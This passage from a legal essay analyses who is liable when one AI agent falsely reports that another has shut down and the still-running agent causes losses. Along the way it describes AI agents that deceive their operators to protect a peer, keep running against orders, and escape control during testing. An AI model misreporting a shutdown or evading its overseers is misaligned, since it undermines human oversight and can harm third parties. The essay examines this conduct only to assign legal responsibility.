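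The outcome may depend on how specifically a court describes the risk. Almost nobody could have predicted that A would misreport B's shutdown and B would then cost V $10 million, but many people could have predicted that an AI agent might misreport a shutdown and that a system left running against orders might do serious damage. Abungu finds that courts generally use the broader description when deciding whether someone was careless. For example, two friends who drink the same amount and drive home are equally careless, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers.

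### Did B's conduct break the chain of causation?

V must prove that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Suppose an honest report from A would have led P to stop B within six hours, but V had already lost $2 million by then. P's and X's carelessness caused at most the other $8 million, while Q's and Y's might have caused the full $10 million.

Without the interaction logs, V may be unable to prove when each part of the loss occurred. Courts sometimes help a claimant whose opponent is responsible for the lack of evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned, with no witnesses, in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. V could argue for the same treatment if P carelessly failed to record what its AI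 agents did.

X and P would then argue that B's conduct was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between the carelessness and the harm. The classic example is someone else's deliberate crime. B cannot commit a crime, so a court may see its conduct as more like the spread of a fire than a burglar's decision. B's lack of legal personality, which defeated the aiding claim, therefore helps V here.

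Even a human's wrongdoing does not break the chain of causation if the defendant should have guarded against that kind of event. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site, badly injuring a worker. New York's highest court let the jury hold the contractor liable for failing to put up a proper barrier, because the purpose of a barrier was to keep cars out of the site. Similarly, the purpose of confirming a shutdown is to detect a system that is still running.

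The type of harm must also be foreseeable. If Q had told P that it was stopping B because B was placing reckless market orders, and V lost money through three more days of such orders, that type of loss was clearly foreseeable. If Q only wanted to save on server fees, and B had never caused any harm, P could argue that a break-in at V was not a foreseeable type of harm. This part of the case could therefore depend on why Q gave the order and whether it told P the reason.

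In the ignored-alert variant, X would blame P's staff for letting B continue. But another party's careless failure to prevent harm does not usually excuse the party that created the danger. X's argument would be stronger if the staff had fully understood what B was doing and decided to leave it on.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, which took effect in January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

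Under the section, a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

These exceptions leave X with many arguments. X cannot argue that it escapes liability because A acted on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what A did, and much of the same evidence would support both arguments. The statute also creates no duty of care, and V must still prove carelessness.

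The wording is hard to apply when two AI agents are involved. X could argue that B caused the harm, and that the ban covers only AI that X itself developed, modified or used. V would reply that the legislature meant to stop companies from blaming software, whoever made it. To use the comparative fault exception, X has to blame Y or Q, because B is neither a person nor an entity. That is much better for V than an argument that leaves nobody responsible.

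### Losses that are only financial

V's claim is most likely to fail because of the type of damage. Negligence law covers physical injury and property damage, but under the economic loss rule it usually doesn't compensate someone for a purely financial loss unless they have a contract or other special relationship with the defendant.

In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller. The company that had chartered the ship couldn't use it during the repairs, but the Supreme Court rejected the company's claim because the propeller belonged to someone else. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's false accounts, and a lender who had relied on them could not recover damages for negligence. Courts limit such claims because they fear that one mistake could make a company liable to an unlimited number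 of people.

A claimant can, however, recover financial losses that follow from damage to its own property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors cut a power cable to a factory and ruined the metal in its furnace. The factory's owner recovered £368 for the metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on it, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from four more melts while the power was off, because that loss did not follow from the damage to the metal.

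What V can recover therefore depends on how B caused the $10 million loss.

| What B did | V's prospects in negligence |
|---|---|
| Disabled a cooling system and destroyed V's equipment | Good, including for profits lost because of the damage |
| Corrupted V's data | Uncertain, because American courts have disagreed about whether data is property |
| Deceived V into sending money, or placed orders that moved a market against V | Poor, because the loss is purely financial |
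| Entered V's systems without damaging them, so that V had to pay for an investigation | Poor, though the federal hacking statute covers some of these costs if V can identify a liable person |

Some states make exceptions. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail Corp.* (1985), a chemical leak from a railway tank car forced an airline to evacuate its terminal at Newark. New Jersey's highest court allowed the airline to claim its lost business because the airline belonged to an identifiable group that the railway should have known was at risk. In 2019, however, California's highest court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers during a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. V would struggle to use even New Jersey's exception, because P had no particular reason to think of V. In Europe, German law generally excludes such losses from its main negligence provision, while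 French law has no general bar.

Under current doctrine, a developer whose AI agent foreseeably defrauds a stranger owes the stranger nothing. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". The law treats the developer the same way as a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and talks about the markets, leading a stranger to invest. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should distinguish the two cases by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it.

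*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some support for this. In that case, New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. The dissent objected that the loss was purely financial. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer is even more closely connected with its AI agent than an employer is with an employee, because the developer made the agent.

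The new duty would help V more against Y than against X. If B stole from V or deceived V, B did something that would be a crime or a tort if a human did it. But A made its false report to P and Q, and V never relied on it. To use the duty against X, V would have to persuade the court to extend it to require care not to release an AI agent that covers up another agent's theft.

### Public nuisance and *California v. OpenAI*

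Negligence law provides no remedy if B runs for three days and harms nobody. Public nuisance law might, because it protects interests the whole community shares, such as health and safety. A government can ask a court to end, or "abate", a dangerous condition before it injures anyone. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order requiring paint companies to pay for removing lead paint hazards from older homes. The money was to prevent future poisoning, not to compensate children already harmed.

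California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used this theory against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two statutes. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public bodies abate a public nuisance. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unfair competition, which includes unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

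The complaint alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure testing and constant monitoring.

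According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The number supports the claim that the risk is continuing, but it does not show how serious each incident was. The attorney general accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details. The state served an investigative subpoena on the company in September, and says that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with mostly public information and redacted messages.

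According to its title, the complaint seeks abatement, an injunction and civil penalties. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices. None of these remedies would compensate a private victim such as V.

An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying when AI agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it is a risky legal defence. If every laboratory knows about the problem, OpenAI can hardly call it unforeseeable, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a company can be negligent even when its competitors follow the same practice.

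OpenAI could instead argue that public nuisance law was not meant to cover this kind of case. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, refusing to extend nuisance law to the making and selling of lawful products. That reasoning helps OpenAI less than it would help most AI companies, because California is complaining about tests that OpenAI itself was running. Florida's earlier suit is closer to the opioid case because it concerns a product already in public use. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state pleaded public nuisance alongside negligence and strict liability.

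In the example, a single AI agent running for three days is probably too small a danger to count as a public nuisance. A state would have a better case against X if hundreds of hosting firms used A and X knew that A misreported shutdowns, though X would cite the opioid decision. If the state won, the court could order X to correct or withdraw A even before anyone was harmed. V could join the suit only by proving a special injury, different from the risk that everyone else faced.

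### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A company that carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, is liable for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The rule comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm that reasonable care cannot remove, and it must not be in common use.

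The Hand calculation shows why some scholars want to apply this rule to AI. If P buys the $200,000 safeguard, it is not negligent and owes nothing, but outsiders still face an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Strict liability would make P pay for that loss too. P would still buy the safeguard, because its total cost would be $300,000 with it and $400,000 without it, and P would also have a reason to look for better safeguards or use A less. V would not need expert testimony on what P should have done.

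The law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to go this far on their own. Older cases support his prediction. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because ordinary care can prevent such leaks, so negligence law was adequate. A judge could reason the same way about a failure to check whether B had stopped. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally imposed strict liability on the users of dangerous things, not their sellers, and that powerful AI may soon be too common to qualify. Testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards removed is a better candidate for strict liability than managing servers. Strict liability would not cover V's financial loss in any case.

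Ramakrishnan also opposes strict liability in principle, because a company would pay for all the harm its AI causes while keeping only part of the benefit. For example, an AI model might teach programming to someone who later uses the skill to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer were liable for that harm, it would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher. In X's case, the developer might stop A from handling shutdowns at all, or make A switch off any questionable system, including ones that hospitals rely on.

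The law professor Gabriel Weil, a leading advocate of strict liability for advanced AI, answers that governments should subsidize socially useful AI and still make developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about a particular capability, since the developer could remove the capability to avoid liability and still keep the subsidy. A subsidy for each useful capability would work better but be very hard to administer. For general-purpose models, Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing than Weil's. The objection is weaker against a narrow rule covering only exceptionally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens.

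### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil's other proposal deals with disasters that no company could pay for. If a company has $5 billion and might cause a $50 billion disaster, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to worry about the last $45 billion. Weil would charge companies for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a smaller, related failure causes a loss they can pay.

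Suppose that one in every 1,000 failures like A's would lead to the $50 billion disaster. The company could not pay $45 billion of that, which comes to $45 million per failure when spread over 1,000 failures. A court would order the liable company to pay V's $10 million plus $45 million in punitive damages. The company would then have a financial reason to prevent the disaster while it could still pay.

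Existing law would make Weil's charge difficult to impose. Punitive damages usually require malice or conscious disregard of a risk, and nobody in the basic example had either, so Weil would relax that requirement. The Supreme Court has also said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. An extra $45 million is 4.5 times V's loss, but if one failure in 100 led to disaster, the extra charge would be $450 million, or 45 times the loss. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and a company would argue that Weil's charge punishes it for harm that nobody suffered. The estimate of one in 1,000 would also be much less reliable than the figures in the Hand calculation.

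The proposal would also not cover near misses in which nobody suffered a loss that the law compensates. If B ran for three days without hurting anyone, there would be no award to increase.

Heavy liability also gives companies a reason not to investigate their own failures. Ramakrishnan considers this especially harmful in AI, where the public depends on developers to discover the risks. If a near miss could cost X $55 million, X might prefer not to find out how often A misreports shutdowns. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and failed to discover or disclose the risk, so that developers would pay less if they investigated and disclosed what they found.

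## Product liability for an AI agent that helps another

In a product liability case, the court examines the product a company sold rather than the company's conduct, which it would examine in a negligence case. If A was defective when X sold it, X may have to pay V even if X took every reasonable precaution. V need not have bought anything from X, because American courts let bystanders sue as well as buyers. Florida's highest court did so in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976).

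Like negligence, however, product liability generally does not cover purely financial loss. In the United States, V's claim is therefore worth pursuing only if B damaged something V owned, such as $10 million of factory equipment. Even then, V would first have to persuade a court that A is a product.

### Is an AI agent a product?

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product in § 19 as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count as products if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property. Software is not tangible, so an AI agent has to meet this second test.

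The best-known ruling on generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that it provided a service. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. The judge drew on an earlier Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver.

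*Garcia* is weak authority because the judge decided only that the case could continue. The parties settled before any court ruled on whether the app was defective, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like this may give claimants false hope.

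AI companies still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. A California court is handling twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT together as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argued in May that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Claimants don't always treat chatbots as products either. *Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that when the insurer Nippon Life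 sued OpenAI in March 2026, it treated the company as a provider of professional services.

Courts had already split over whether social media is a product. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined each disputed feature separately and let some of the product claims proceed. The feature-by-feature approach suits V's claim, which concerns what A did on P's servers rather than any opinion A expressed.

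X could argue that a false shutdown report is information, not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a chart is a technical tool like a compass. A's report is closer to a compass reading than to a book about mushrooms, because P used it to find out whether a machine was running.

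### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI systems are products by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify them as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the *AI LEAD Act*, the definition of an AI system includes software that can take actions toward "human- or machine-defined objectives". That definition would cover A even if A had set itself the goal of saving B.

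The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would make a developer strictly liable for harm from an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if the developer had taken all possible care. P would be in a better position than X, because a deployer takes on a developer's liability if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and P did neither. But if X were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, P could be held liable in X's place and then have to try to recover the money from X.

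If V is a company, it might not be able to sue under the Act. The Act's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but it allows only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals to sue. V would probably have to rely on state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page, and it has not left. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Hawley has since introduced another bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according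 to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), so neither bill is likely to pass easily.

### Manufacturing and warning defects

If A is a product, V must show that it was defective. The Restatement recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a loose bolt in one car out of thousands. The maker is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care. A corrupted copy of A would qualify, but P's copy would not if every copy of A sometimes misreports shutdowns.

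V could argue that the AI agent has a manufacturing defect, because X's intended design was an agent that reports truthfully and training produced something else. The argument is attractive because a developer specifies the behaviour it wants and then trains a model that may not match. A court would probably still reject it, because ordinary software bugs also depart from what the developer wanted, and almost every software error would then be a manufacturing defect.

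The warning claim is simpler. If X knew or should have known that A sometimes misreports shutdowns, it could have told customers, at almost no cost, to confirm shutdowns by other means. If X learned of the problem after the sale, it may also have had to warn existing customers, because § 10 of the Restatement requires a post-sale warning when a reasonable seller would give one.

V must also prove that a warning would have made a difference. Under Florida law, for example, a claim can fail if the user never read the warnings that came with the product. If P's staff ignored A's manual, X will argue that adding a warning to it would not have prevented the damage to V's equipment. X could also argue that a professional hosting company already knew the risk from published research, but this could hurt X's own defense, since X must then have known the risk too.

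### A safer design and its cost

Under § 2(b) of the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. V therefore has to say what X should have built.

The obvious alternative design is an AI agent with no tendency to protect other AI systems, but V may be unable to prove that X could have built one, because the cause of peer-preservation is still unknown. The National Law Review suggests that generative AI systems may not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot say precisely why such a system makes the choices it does.

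That difficulty mostly concerns changes to the model itself. X could instead have added ordinary software around the model, such as a separate program that checks whether a system is still running and sends the result directly to a human. The confirmation step Yao favours is a similar change. X could also have sold A without the ability to handle shutdowns.

As in the negligence example, suppose that the 100 hosting firms using A order 20,000 shutdowns a year, A misreports 200 of them, and four of the systems left running each destroy $10 million of someone's property. These figures and the others below are invented.

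| Design | Yearly cost of the change | Expected yearly loss to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as sold | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |
| A with a separate program that checks each shutdown | $1 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| A with no role in shutdowns, which staff carry out instead | $8 million | $5 million | $13 million |

Either alternative is better than A as sold. V needs only one, and the separate check is easier to defend because it leaves A nearly as useful to customers.

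The least certain figure is still how often a system left running causes serious damage. X's check would be worth its cost if this happened more than once in 1,500 times. At a rate of one in 150, P could reasonably decline to buy its own $200,000 safeguard, but X would still have to include the check because it can spread the cost over all its customers.

X would argue that the check might raise false alarms, delay urgent shutdowns or fail on some customers' systems. V would need an expert to answer these points. In California, V could shift much of this burden to X. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

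V might also rely on the failure itself as evidence. Section 3 of the Restatement lets a jury infer a defect from an incident of a kind that ordinarily results from one, if other causes do not fully explain it. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may be able to infer fault without examining the car's data. A jury might likewise infer a defect from a log that records B as stopped while B is running, unless P had connected A to the wrong server.

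### When B does the damage

X's next defence would be that A never touched V's equipment. B destroyed it, and B is another company's product.

Courts have dealt with this problem in car crash cases. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove a steering column into a driver's head. The column's design had not caused the collision, but a federal appeals court held that General Motors could be liable for the injuries the design had added. Likewise, X could be liable for the part of the damage that an honest report would have prevented.

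X would cite *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). A sailor's family sued companies that had supplied pumps and valves to the US Navy, although the asbestos that killed him came from other companies' parts. California's highest court ruled for the companies, holding that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or the manufacturer participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the products. V can meet the first exception because A, unlike the pumps and valves, which had worked properly, failed at a task it was supposed to perform, and that failure kept B running.

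V's strongest claim is that A reported a shutdown that had not happened. If V instead described the defect as a tendency to protect other systems, X could show that this tendency has benefits. For example, an AI agent that hesitates before deleting a clinic's only patient records may be helping its operator. The false report has no such benefit, and an open refusal would have let P's staff decide for themselves.

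### Is B's failure to stop a defect in B?

If A never passed on the stop order, B kept running as a program normally does when nobody stops it, without disobeying any order. V has a much stronger claim against Y if B received the order and kept running anyway.

Even in the first case, V could argue that Y should not have designed B to depend on P to shut it down. Y could have designed B to switch itself off unless Q renewed its permission every six hours, much as some trains brake automatically when the driver stops responding. Q could then have stopped B by withholding the next renewal, and A's false report would not have mattered. This would work only if the renewal came from Q. If P's server management renewed it automatically, A might have kept B running anyway.

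How disruptive this design would be depends on what B does. An interruption every time Q's staff miss a renewal might be tolerable for a program that compiles marketing reports, but not for one that monitors patients. Y could also say that it reasonably expected hosting companies to be able to switch off programs on their own servers. This is a good argument against requiring renewals in every AI agent, but it is weaker if Y knew that customers would leave shutdowns to other AI agents.

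V may do better to focus on what B did to the equipment. If a flaw in B's design caused the damage, that flaw is a defect whether or not anyone tried to stop B.

### Components that choose one another

Section 5 of the Restatement makes the supplier of a component liable if the component itself is defective and causes harm. If the component is sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made the product defective. A company that sells ordinary switches does not have to investigate every machine that might contain one.

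This rule works reasonably well for the model inside an AI agent. If X built A on a model licensed from another company, X assembled the product and the other company supplied a component. In *Garcia*, the judge also let claims proceed against Google because of its involvement in Character.AI's technology, as Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2025). V could sue the model's supplier if the model itself tended to misreport shutdowns, or if the supplier had helped X put the model in charge of shutdowns.

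The rule fits A and B badly, because neither is a part of the other. They came together on P's servers when Q became P's customer. The rule fits even less well when AI agents choose their own partners. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that the doctrine assumes fixed components that somebody selected in advance. If an AI agent picks another company's agent while running, a court must decide whether the first agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified.

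Suppose again that A cannot stop B and hires an AI agent from company R, and that agent falsely confirms that B has stopped. X and P can each say they never chose R's agent. R can say that its agent was one of thousands on a marketplace and that R had no part in P's shutdown procedure. R's argument is weak if its agent was defective, but V may be unable to prove what went wrong inside the agent.

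V can avoid much of this difficulty by treating A's freedom to choose as part of A's design, because V would then not need to establish who assembled anything. X decided that A could hire strangers and accept their word about a shutdown, and a safer version would have checked that the shutdown had happened.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law is clearer about software, since the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes it in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but X sells A commercially.

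The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Someone injured in a state that misses the deadline cannot normally enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but the courts there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

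V cannot use the Directive for a commercial loss. Article 5 gives compensation only to natural persons, which excludes companies. Article 6 covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. So even a sole trader could not recover for a factory machine that B destroyed, although an American court might allow that claim.

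Suppose instead that B disabled equipment at a clinic and injured a patient. The patient could sue X and Y, and an insurer that had paid for the treatment could take over the claim.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after its release, and the reasonably foreseeable effect on it of other products likely to be used with it. The second factor closely fits peer-preservation, since A's behaviour changed because of B. Another factor applies to products whose purpose is to prevent damage. If X sold A as a tool for stopping dangerous systems, A's failure to stop one supports a finding that A is defective. The patient does not have to prove that a safer design existed.

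The Directive also handles connected AI agents better than the American component rule does, because under the Directive a component can be something merely "inter-connected with" a product. If X authorised or consented to A's connection with R's agent, and that agent was defective, X is liable for the damage it caused. A court would still have to decide whether opening A to a marketplace amounts to consent to every agent on it.

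The patient can also get evidence more easily. Once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order X to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If X refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that A was defective. The same presumption applies if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if A broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, possibly one in the EU AI Act. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. X can rebut any of these presumptions.

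The disclosure rule applies only to evidence a defendant holds. P probably has most of the interaction logs, but it is not liable under the Directive unless it built A for its own use or substantially modified it, so the patient might have to use national procedure to get the logs from P.

Under Article 11, X escapes liability if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while A was under its control. After the experiments of 2026, that would be very hard to prove. Showing that nobody knew how to fix the defect would not help X, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered it. Member states may remove this defence, within limits. X also has a defence if the defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or updates within X's control, or from X's failure to supply an update needed for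 safety.

If both A and B were defective, Article 12 allows the patient to recover the full amount from either X or Y, who would then settle their shares under national law. Under Article 13, P's failure to check A's report would not reduce what X owes the patient. X could owe less only if the patient, or someone for whom the patient was responsible, had been at fault.

The United Kingdom does not have to adopt these rules because it has left the EU. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so software that a customer downloads may not qualify. The Act also excludes damage to business property.

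The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped V more. It would have let businesses as well as individuals claim for any kind of damage that national law compensates. V would still have had to prove that a company was at fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. V therefore has to rely on each country's negligence law.

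### Models still under test

Product liability usually begins when a company supplies a product to someone else. Masnick (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit* that the AI agents in the summer's best-known break-ins escaped during testing. It is hard to say that a developer sold a model it never released.

In the United States, the Restatement applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability claim would keep this limit, since it requires the defect to exist "at the time of sale or distribution". In Europe, Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

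A European claimant could try to get around this defence by arguing that the developer had put the agent into service itself. The Directive covers companies that develop a product for their own use, and it treats a product as put into service once a business starts using it in the EU, even if nobody has sold it there. A developer that used an unreleased AI agent to manage its own servers in Ireland would probably have put it into service. A test is harder to describe as use, because its purpose is to find out whether the product is fit to be used. A test run entirely in California would not count as use in the EU anyway.

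The developer has a weaker defence if it was testing a model that customers could already buy. It could still argue that the test version lacked the safeguards on the version it sold, so the product that caused the harm was not on the market. A victim of an escaped test model would therefore usually have to prove that the developer ran the test carelessly. X and Y cannot argue that their products were not on the market, because they had already supplied A and B to customers.

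## Dividing the loss among several companies

Suppose B destroyed $10 million of V's equipment and V wins against all four companies. The court must decide how much V can collect from each company and what the companies owe one another.

### One loss with several causes

Under the usual test, called but-for causation, a company's fault caused the loss if the loss would not have happened without it. One loss can have several but-for causes. If Y had built B properly, B would not have destroyed the equipment, and if A had reported honestly, P would have stopped B in time. Both statements can be true, so neither X nor Y avoids liability by blaming the other.

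The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the loss. If a second AI agent had been overheating the same machines, and each agent alone would have ruined them, both developers could say that the loss would have happened anyway. Courts reject that argument and treat both agents' actions as causes.

A court then tries to divide the loss by cause. X and P, for example, owe nothing for damage that came too early for an honest report to prevent. If nobody can separate that damage from the rest, the loss is indivisible. American courts once expected the claimant to prove each defendant's portion, but Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* describes how they moved this burden to the defendants. Missing logs can therefore hurt X and P, who want to prove that some of the damage came too early to prevent.

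Courts divide an indivisible loss by comparative fault, so the jury assigns each party at fault a percentage of the blame. Under Michigan's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*, the jury also considers people who are not in the lawsuit. A and B receive no percentage because neither is a person.

A court may also assign V a share of the fault, for example for ignoring an overheating alarm. If V was 10% at fault, it would recover $9 million in most states. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) explains that any fault by the claimant defeats the claim in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia. V would recover nothing there. Another 33 states bar a claimant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, which is 50% in some states and 51% in others.

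### When one company cannot pay

Assume that the jury finds Y 40% at fault, X 25%, P 20% and Q 15%, and that V did nothing wrong. Q is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, so V cannot recover the share of Q, which is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, V can collect the whole $10 million from any one company. That company can then claim contribution, which requires the others to repay whatever it paid beyond its own share. Some states also reallocate an insolvent company's share among the solvent ones in proportion to their fault. Y, X and P together have 85% of the fault, so Y pays 40/85 of the loss, X 25/85 and P 20/85.

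| | Several liability | Joint and several liability with reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Y | $4 million | $4.71 million |
| X | $2.5 million | $2.94 million |
| P | $2 million | $2.35 million |
| Q | $0 | $0 |
| V's uncompensated loss | $1.5 million | $0 |

Without reallocation, the outcome for the companies would depend on whom V chose to pursue. If V collected everything from P, P could recover $4 million from Y and $2.5 million from X, but would bear the remaining $3.5 million, although it was only 20% at fault.

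The *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act* (1955), which many states have adopted at least in part, divides liability equally rather than by fault. Three solvent companies sharing the whole loss equally would each pay about $3.33 million, so Y would pay less than under a fault-based division and P would pay more.

V's result therefore depends heavily on the state. The law firm Kennedys counts fifteen jurisdictions that keep pure joint and several liability, while most states have modified it. The traditional justification is that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is worse than overcharging a company that was partly to blame. Minnesota has largely moved away from this view. The Minnesota Legislature's *2007 Minnesota Statutes* keep joint liability for a defendant more than 50% at fault, for people who act in a common scheme, for intentional wrongs and for certain environmental and public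 health claims. None of the four companies reaches 50%, so V would probably lose Q's $1.5 million there. The statute provides for reallocating shares that cannot be collected, but in *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud* (2014) the state supreme court held that a defendant who is only severally liable does not have to pay another's share.

Under section 1431.2 of California's Civil Code, which voters approved in 1986, liability for non-economic damages such as pain and distress is several only. Liability for economic damages, such as repair costs and lost business, is still joint.

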